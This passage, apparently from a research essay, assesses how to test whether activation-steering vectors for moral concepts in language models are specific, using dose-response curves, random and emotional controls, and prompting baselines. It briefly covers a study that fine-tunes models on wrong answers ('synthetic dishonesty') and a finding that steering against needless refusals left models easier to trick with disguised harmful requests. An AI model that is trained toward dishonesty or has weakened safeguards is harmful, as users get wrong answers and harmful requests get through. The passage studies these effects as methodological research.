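| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 3.59 | 0.18 |

The gap is about 45 times as large at a dose of 20 as at a dose of 1. Most of this is simple scaling. If a vector affects its target slightly more than other things, multiplying the dose by 20 multiplies the difference by 20. The remaining factor of about 2.2 appears in the last column as a rise from 0.08 to 0.18. So the directions have more effect per unit of dose at higher doses, but nearly all of that increase comes between doses of 2 and 10.

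Even this increase needn't mean that steering became more selective. A gap of 0.08 could come from effects of 0.10 and 0.02, where steering would be quite selective, or from effects of 1.08 and 1.00, where it would not. The gap grows with the dose in both cases. Reblitz-Richardson reports only the difference, so we can't calculate the ratio of the two effects.

The experiment also lacks a random control. A random vector labelled "care" would also affect care a little more or a little less than the other foundations, and the difference would grow with the dose. These differences would tend to cancel when averaged over six random vectors, so a positive average is some evidence of a specific effect. But without random vectors we don't know how large an average could arise by chance. Reblitz-Richardson calls the results preliminary for this reason and adds that the strongest effects, at a dose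 of 20, come from hidden states unlike those the model normally produces.

The experiment has no negative doses, but it includes a related test in which a foundation's direction is removed from the hidden states. This harmed continuations about that foundation more than continuations about the others, and the gap widened from −0.12 at layer 4 to −0.32 at layer 14. Adding the directions favoured the matching foundations and removing them did the opposite, which general damage would not easily explain. The widening is harder to interpret because hidden states usually have larger norms at later layers, so removing a direction at layer 14 may take away a larger component.

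### Both signs producing more errors

A study of honesty shows how a dose-response curve can look when damage dominates. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari calls the second copy's behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" because nothing suggests that this copy encodes the right answer and withholds it. The steering vector was the dishonest copy's average hidden state minus the honest copy's.

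Zolfaghari then added the vector to the honest copy and counted its wrong answers to 60 questions. If the vector carried dishonesty, positive doses should have produced more errors and negative doses fewer. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers at three of the five doses, together with the two parts of the effect in percentage points. One model appears three times because Zolfaghari trained it with three random seeds.

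| Model | Dose −2 | No steering | Dose +2 | Common part | Sign-dependent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0 | 53.3 | 80.0 | +14.2 | +12.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.3 | 43.3 | 61.7 | +16.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 45.0 | 60.0 | +13.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, seed 42 | 53.3 | 48.3 | 56.7 | +6.7 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, seed 123 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 60.0 | +10.8 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, seed 456 | 70.0 | 46.7 | 71.7 | +24.2 | +0.8 |
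| Pythia-1.4B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In six of the seven runs, steering with either sign produced more errors than no steering. With 60 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the effect of the sign is within the noise everywhere except in Llama. Even in Llama, it nearly disappears at half the dose, where the error rate was 78.3% with a negative sign and 80.0% with a positive one.

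Sample answers suggest why. The models wrote sensible answers without steering, but with it they often repeated a word or short string dozens of times. Llama was the worst affected. The scoring method compared each answer with a correct and an incorrect reference answer and picked the closer match, so even gibberish was classified as correct or incorrect.

Zolfaghari used very large doses, stated as multiples of the normal hidden-state length. The smallest dose, 1, added a vector as long as the hidden state and was five times the largest dose that Yu and colleagues used. If the added vector is perpendicular to the hidden state, a dose of 1 rotates the hidden state by 45 degrees and a dose of 2 by 63 degrees. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the vector would do at doses where the model still writes normally, and Zolfaghari rightly draws no causal conclusion from it.

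Even a clean dose-response curve would have been hard to interpret, because the direction seems to depend heavily on the wording of the questions. A classifier based on the same kind of direction told the two copies apart almost perfectly on the original questions, but did little better than chance when Zolfaghari reworded them.

### Choosing layers by their curves

Yu and colleagues' curves look much better, but partly because of how they chose them. For each foundation, they filtered for layers with an upward slope and an R² of at least 0.9, then reported the one with the steepest slope. Because the filter requires a nearly straight line, their result shows only that 68 of the 70 pairs of model and foundation had at least one layer that passed it.

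The condition is easy to satisfy. Suppose every layer gives a straight line, and a random vector is equally likely to slope up or down at each. If the 32 layers were independent, the chance of no upward slope would be about one in four billion. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so suppose they amount to only five independent chances. One random vector in 32 would then fail, or about two out of 70, which is how many actually failed. Five is a guess, but the calculation shows that the pass rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for random vectors put through the same selection. Also requiring a p-value below 0.05 excludes nothing, because with seven points an R² of 0.9 already guarantees a p-value below 0.002.

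Their own knowledge test shows how easily a straight line can appear. At the five doses they report for MMLU between −0.20 and +0.20, a moral vector changed the accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-14B by −0.90, −0.40, 0, +0.05 and +0.35 points. A line fitted to these changes slopes upwards with an R² of 0.93, so it passes the filter. The line for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B also passes, with an R² of 0.94, although accuracy varied by less than half a point. These fits are not good evidence that the vectors represent general knowledge.

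Choosing the steepest layer also exaggerates the slope. The readout has almost no random noise, but it has quirks, such as the wording of particular questions, and the steepest layer is likely to be one where these quirks happened to make the slope steeper. Yu and colleagues could check this by using half the questions to choose the layer and the other half to measure the slope. Their test on the values questionnaire comes close, since they kept the layer fixed, but it used a different vector.

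They had good reasons to select layers. Some respond to steering much more than others, and without the filter they would sometimes have picked one of the first two layers, where noise produced steep but poorly fitting slopes. Selection also can't turn a negligible effect into a large one. The half-point change in the instruction-tuned Mistral would still be impressive if random vectors, with layers selected the same way, never produced a change close to that size.

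### When a curve turns back

Bradford Hill thought that a higher death rate among light smokers than heavy ones would weaken the case against smoking but not necessarily destroy it, because the true relationship might be more complex. Similarly, a curve that rises and then falls does not necessarily mean that an experiment has failed, though people often read it that way.

Strengthening a moral motive can improve a model's behaviour up to a point and then make it worse. Suppose steering gradually increases a model's concern for other people, and we ask it to comment on a friend's bad novel. With little concern it is harsh, with more it is honest but kind, and with a great deal it lies to spare the friend's feelings. If a grader rated how well the model treated the friend, the scores would rise and then fall, even though the model's concern kept increasing.

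The curve may also turn because steering has damaged the model, rather than because of anything to do with the concept. This might be why Qwen2.5-7B's offers rose again when Sun and Zhang steered it strongly away from altruism. If so, fluency should get worse at about the dose where the curve turns, and the part of the curve before the turn may still be informative.

A curve that flattens but keeps rising is less of a problem. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) scores dose-response curves by rank correlation, which measures only how consistently higher doses go with higher scores, so such a curve still gets the maximum of 1. The third Gemma-2-2B run in Zolfaghari's experiment would get 0.1, although its error rate varied by 25 points. However, rank correlation doesn't measure steepness, so a tiny but steady rise also gets a 1.

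A turn in the curve counts most against a moral explanation when it occurs at modest doses, the text is still fluent, and nobody predicted it. An experimenter could explain any curve by saying that the concept must work in a more complicated way. In the novel example, if too much concern made the score fall, the answers just past the peak should contain kind lies. If they contain harsh criticism or muddled prose instead, the fall has some other cause.

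## Which comparisons a specificity test needs

A dose-response curve for a single score can't show that a vector is specific, because specificity depends on what else the experimenter measures and what the vector is compared with. A care vector may look specific if the only other test is geography, but much less so if fairness is tested too. Its effect may look large compared with that of a random vector, but ordinary compared with that of a sadness vector.

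### General, control and robust specificity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. Control specificity means that it preserves behaviour closely related to the target. Robust specificity means that it still preserves this related behaviour when conditions change, for example when the prompt is misleading. Of the 12 earlier steering papers that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity at least in part, and none tested robust specificity.

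One of their experiments steers a model to follow a passage in the prompt when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. In their example, the question is who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The correct answer is Arkansas, but the passage names Duke, so the steered model should answer Duke. The test of control specificity leaves out the passage, and the model should still answer Arkansas. The robust test supplies a passage about Kentucky's win in 1996, which the model should ignore.

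Steering with a difference-of-averages vector made Llama-3.1-8B follow the contradicting passage more often, up from 35% to 52% of the time. The model's accuracy hardly changed without a passage (from 49% to 48%), but it fell from 46% to 25% with an irrelevant passage. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with an irrelevant passage fell from 25% to 4%. Goyal and Daumé tried five steering methods on four models, and all 20 combinations lost accuracy when the passage was irrelevant, although most passed the other two checks and the interventions had been designed to protect answers given without a passage.

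Their other experiment, on reducing needless refusals, had a similar result. The steered models mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests but became easier to trick with disguised ones. Goyal and Daumé suggest this happens because disguised requests produce hidden states close to those of harmless requests, so steering meant for harmless requests also affects disguised ones.

The basketball result may be evidence that the vector is misnamed as much as evidence of side effects. A model that relies more on whatever passage it has will follow the one about Duke and be misled by the one about Kentucky. "Reliance on the passage" would then describe the vector better than "faithfulness to relevant information". Goyal and Daumé also compared the steered models only with unsteered ones, so we don't know how much a random vector would have reduced accuracy.

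All three kinds of specificity apply to moral experiments. Take a care vector and the story of Alex's accidental €30:

- **General:** the model should still write clearly and know that half of €30 is €15.
- **Control:** it should still recognise that the money belongs to the bank, and it shouldn't start condemning harmless acts.
- **Robust:** its view of who owns the money should stay the same if the story mentions that Alex's neighbour is grieving for a dog, or if someone tells the story in another language.

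Choosing the related judgements requires some moral theory. A utilitarian thinks fairness matters because of its effects on welfare, so on that view greater concern for welfare should change some verdicts about fairness. Yu and colleagues count the shifts in Schwartz values and political ideology as support for their vectors, because moral psychology predicts them. Someone who wanted to change care alone would call the same shifts side effects. Experimenters therefore need to say in advance which judgements should change and which should not.

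### What each comparison rules out

Comparing steered answers with unsteered ones shows whether anything changed. If the model samples its answers at random, the experimenter should also run it twice without steering to see how much the answers vary by chance.

One random vector of the same length is not enough as a control. With 19, a moral vector that was no different from the random ones would have a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect. But random vectors are a weak control, because a vector can easily have a larger effect than they do.

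Yang and colleagues use a more realistic control. They shuffle the examples for a concept into two arbitrary groups and subtract one group's average from the other's. The result reflects how real hidden states vary, but has no systematic connection with the concept. Before using such a vector as a control, an experimenter should check its length. With 72 examples in each group, the two averages will typically differ by

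√(1/72 + 1/72) = 1/6

of the usual distance between a hidden state and the average. Without rescaling, the shuffled vector could seem harmless just because it is short.

Comparison with a vector for a non-moral concept tests whether any meaningful change to the text would move the moral score. A fair comparison can follow Reblitz-Richardson, who used six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. Each concept had as many training pairs as a moral foundation, and each example had its own matched neutral sentence.

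These concepts are still fairly weak controls for steering, since few people would expect a care vector to work through the past tense. Emotional concepts are more plausible alternative explanations, and Reblitz-Richardson names a matched emotional set as the control still missing. For a care vector, the set might include sadness, fear and tenderness, all built from scenes in which nobody does anything wrong. A rival moral target, as in Xu and Sun's competing-target test, is an even stricter control. The experimenter should also check that the comparison vector works on its own target, because a sadness vector that doesn't make the model sound sad is a poor control for sadness.

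### Comparing one drug with another

Drug trials have a similar problem, because a placebo controls for people's expectations but can't show whether any drug that acts on the brain would have had the same effect. To test that, researchers need an active comparator, another drug with effects of its own.

Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, describe an experiment of this kind, published in 2010. Volunteers judged moral dilemmas after taking citalopram (which enhances the action of serotonin), atomoxetine (which acts on noradrenaline) or a placebo. Each volunteer took all three at different times, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. Volunteers were less willing to endorse harming one person to save many when they were on citalopram than when they were on atomoxetine or the placebo. The effect appeared only in emotionally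 vivid cases, such as pushing a man off a footbridge.

Citalopram also made people less likely to reject unfair offers in a game where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but it didn't change how fair they thought the offers were. In Goyal and Daumé's terms, this is evidence of control specificity, because a closely related judgement stayed the same.

A later experiment shows how the conclusion can depend on what is measured. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 volunteers citalopram or a placebo and had them trade money for painful electric shocks, some to a stranger and some to themselves. Citalopram raised the price they put on a shock to the stranger from 44p to 73p, and on a shock to themselves from 35p to 60p. Changes in pain threshold, impulsiveness or mood didn't explain the effect, and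 Crockett and colleagues conclude that the drug affects how people weigh harm in general. If they had measured only the price of shocks to the stranger, they might have concluded that it makes people more altruistic.

In a second group, levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, reduced the extra weight people gave to a stranger's pain over their own. Citalopram had no detectable effect on this extra weight. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two drugs' effects on it, so the evidence for a contrast is weaker than the separate results suggest.

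A care vector needs a similar check. If it makes a model less likely to allow Alex to hurt a stranger, the experimenter should test whether it also makes the model less likely to allow Alex to scratch his own car. Experimenters studying moral behaviour can also copy the blinding by not telling graders which answers came from a steered model.

### Whether prompting is a fair standard

Prompting is a particularly demanding comparison. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published an evaluation suite that compares steering methods with prompts that tell the model to include a given concept in every answer. They tested up to 500 concepts on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A judge model scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

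The suite also tracks side effects on eleven measures: fluency, relevance to the question, instruction following, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. It divides each change by the measure's full range, counts losses as positive and improvements as negative, and averages the eleven results to get a composite score. For example, if fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its two-point scale, accuracy in mathematics falls by 2 percentage points and nothing else changes, the composite is (0.20 + 0.02) / 11 = 0.02.

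Any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt also had a larger composite side effect. This result didn't depend much on giving the eleven measures equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99% of them no competing method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. The figure was still about 90% when they favoured weights concentrated on a few measures.

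The table shows the larger model's gain in expression and loss of relevance on 50 concepts, both measured on two-point scales, for questions in English and four other languages. A-PSR is one of the strongest steering methods and learns its intervention using written prompts.

| Method | Gain, English | Gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
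| Written prompt | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Shuffled examples | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt did but lost more relevance. The difference of averages, the method behind most moral steering vectors, expressed the concepts less strongly and lost more relevance. Its side effect grew in other languages although its intended effect did not shrink, which is another case of poor robust specificity.

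Gains and losses cancel out in the composite, which is a weakness for moral experiments. Suppose steering makes a model refuse an extra 20% of harmful requests and an extra 20% of harmless ones. These changes count as an improvement of 0.20 and a loss of 0.20, so the composite is zero. The suite's results also may not carry over to moral judgement, because it tests whether a model can bring up a concept, even where it is off-topic, and not whether the concept changes a verdict.

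Prompting is a fair standard for judging steering as a means of control, since a user who wants more compassionate answers has little reason to choose a method with a worse trade-off. It is a less fair standard when the aim is to explain the model's behaviour. Doctors can find out which muscle a nerve controls by stimulating the nerve. Asking the patient to raise an arm produces a smoother movement with fewer side effects, but doesn't show which nerve was responsible. A prompt likewise changes many internal states at once, so it can work better than a steering vector even if we learn less from it about any one of those states.

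Prompting can still help with explanation by showing what else changes when a model follows an instruction to apply a concept. If steering with a care vector causes a refusal that also appears when the model is prompted to care more about others, the refusal is no reason to doubt the vector. A fair comparison of side effects uses a steering strength that shifts the target as much as the prompt does. But a prompted model may only be playing a role, so closely matching side effects wouldn't show that the vector explains the model's ordinary judgements.

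### Five criteria for a moral verdict

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, combine several checks in one experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They wrote 284 pairs of unfinished sentences that differ by a short phrase, such as one about lying to save lives and one about lying to save face. They built a vector from the difference between the model's internal activity on the two sentences and added it in ten layers at the last token. Their readout was the model's preference for words like "acceptable" over words like "wrong" as the continuation. They set five criteria:

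1. The preference should move in the expected direction.
2. It should move further than a threshold calibrated on neutral prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about the capital of France.
3. The answers to neutral prompts should stay the same.
4. The effect should depend on the dose.
5. Reversing the vector should reverse the effect.

At the best dose (1.2), 20.1% of the pairs moved past the threshold in the expected direction, and the answers to neutral prompts did not change in any of the 852 checks. The criteria are sensible, but the experiment applies some of them loosely. Before the main test, Liga and Yu tried each vector on its own pair and flipped its sign if it pushed the wrong way, which makes movement towards approval less surprising.

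The threshold came from neutral prompts at doses of up to 1.0, so it is too low for a dose of 1.2. At a dose of 1.0, only 3.5% of the pairs succeeded. If every shift grows in proportion to the dose, the threshold should rise by at least 20%, and the success rate at 1.2 would be no higher than 3.5%. The shifts may not be proportional, but the headline result depends on where the threshold is set. Liga and Yu acknowledge that they chose the best dose using the same pairs on which they reported success.

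The perfect specificity score is less impressive than it looks because the experiment measures moral and neutral prompts differently. A small change in the preference between words can count as a success on a moral prompt, but steering fails on a neutral prompt only if it changes the text of the answer. Yet the threshold for success on moral prompts is defined so that 5% of the changes measured on neutral prompts exceed it.

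The neutral prompts concern topics like weather and geography, so they test only whether the vector leaves unrelated topics unaffected. A vector that made the model approve of everything could satisfy all five criteria. Ruling that out would require testing the vector on related moral questions and comparing it with a vector for approval in non-moral matters, such as whether a meal or a film is acceptable. Liga and Yu leave comparisons with random and shuffled vectors to future work.

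### An audit of an invented care vector

The following example and its numbers are invented. An experimenter builds a care vector and tests it at doses of 5%, 10% and 20% of the normal hidden-state length. The experimenter compares it with no steering, 19 random vectors, a sadness vector that works on its own target, and a prompt to give more weight to harm. Each row of the table uses 1,000 questions, so the standard error of each percentage for a single condition is at most about 1.6 points. The rows for moral verdicts exclude refusals, and the random column shows the average over the 19 vectors.

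| Measure (%) | No steering | Care 5% | Care 10% | Care 20% | Random 10% | Sadness 10% | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts judged wrong (target) | 60 | 66 | 72 | 80 | 60 | 65 | 73 |
| Unfair acts judged wrong (related) | 50 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| Same unfair acts, irrelevant sad detail added | 51 | 55 | 63 | 72 | 51 | 63 | 53 |
| Harmless disrespect judged wrong (unrelated) | 40 | 40 | 41 | 53 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
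| Questions refused | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Coherent answers | 99 | 99 | 98 | 85 | 99 | 98 | 99 |

The effects are easiest to assess at the highest steering strength, where the model refuses more, writes less coherently and condemns every kind of act more often, including harmless disrespect such as mopping a floor with a flag. This shows that strong steering changes the model's answers, but not that it changes the model's concern for harm in particular.

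At 10%, condemnation of harmful acts rises by 12 points, while none of the 19 random vectors raises it by more than 2. Refusals and coherence hardly change. This justifies the claim that the vector has a causal effect, and the vector passes the general test. It also does fairly well on the control test, since condemnation of unfair acts rises by only 4 points and condemnation of disrespect by 1. The effect on harm is three times the effect on unfairness at both lower doses, but only 1.4 times at the highest.

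The sadness vector raises condemnation of harmful acts by 5 points, so sadness might account for almost half of the care vector's 12-point effect. The other 7 points tentatively suggest that the care vector contains something besides sadness that affects verdicts about harm. The care vector's effect on verdicts about unfair acts is no larger than the sadness vector's.

The vector fails the robust test. When the stories about unfairness include an irrelevant sad detail, it raises condemnation by 12 points, compared with 4 points without the detail. The prompt shifts the target by about as much as the vector does, but it raises condemnation of the stories with the sad detail by only 2 points. The model can therefore condemn harm more often without becoming so sensitive to irrelevant sadness, which suggests that the side effect comes from this vector and not from concern for harm itself.

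People who hold the four views could accept all these numbers and still disagree. Someone who thinks predictable steering explains moral judgement would point to the steady rise at the two lower doses and treat the irrelevant details as a flaw to correct. Someone who demands specificity would say that calling the vector "care" isn't yet justified, and would want to compare it with a fairness vector or test it again after removing its sadness component.

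Those who treat side effects as evidence of how the model is organised might infer that it links suffering with unfairness. In the unsteered column, however, the sad detail raises condemnation by only 1 point, which fits poorly with such a link. They would need to find the link in other unsteered answers, preferably after predicting where it should appear. Those who think steering gives control without explanation would not be much swayed by a better score in any row. They would want to know whether interchange interventions between unsteered stories with and without a victim change the verdict as their account of the model predicts.
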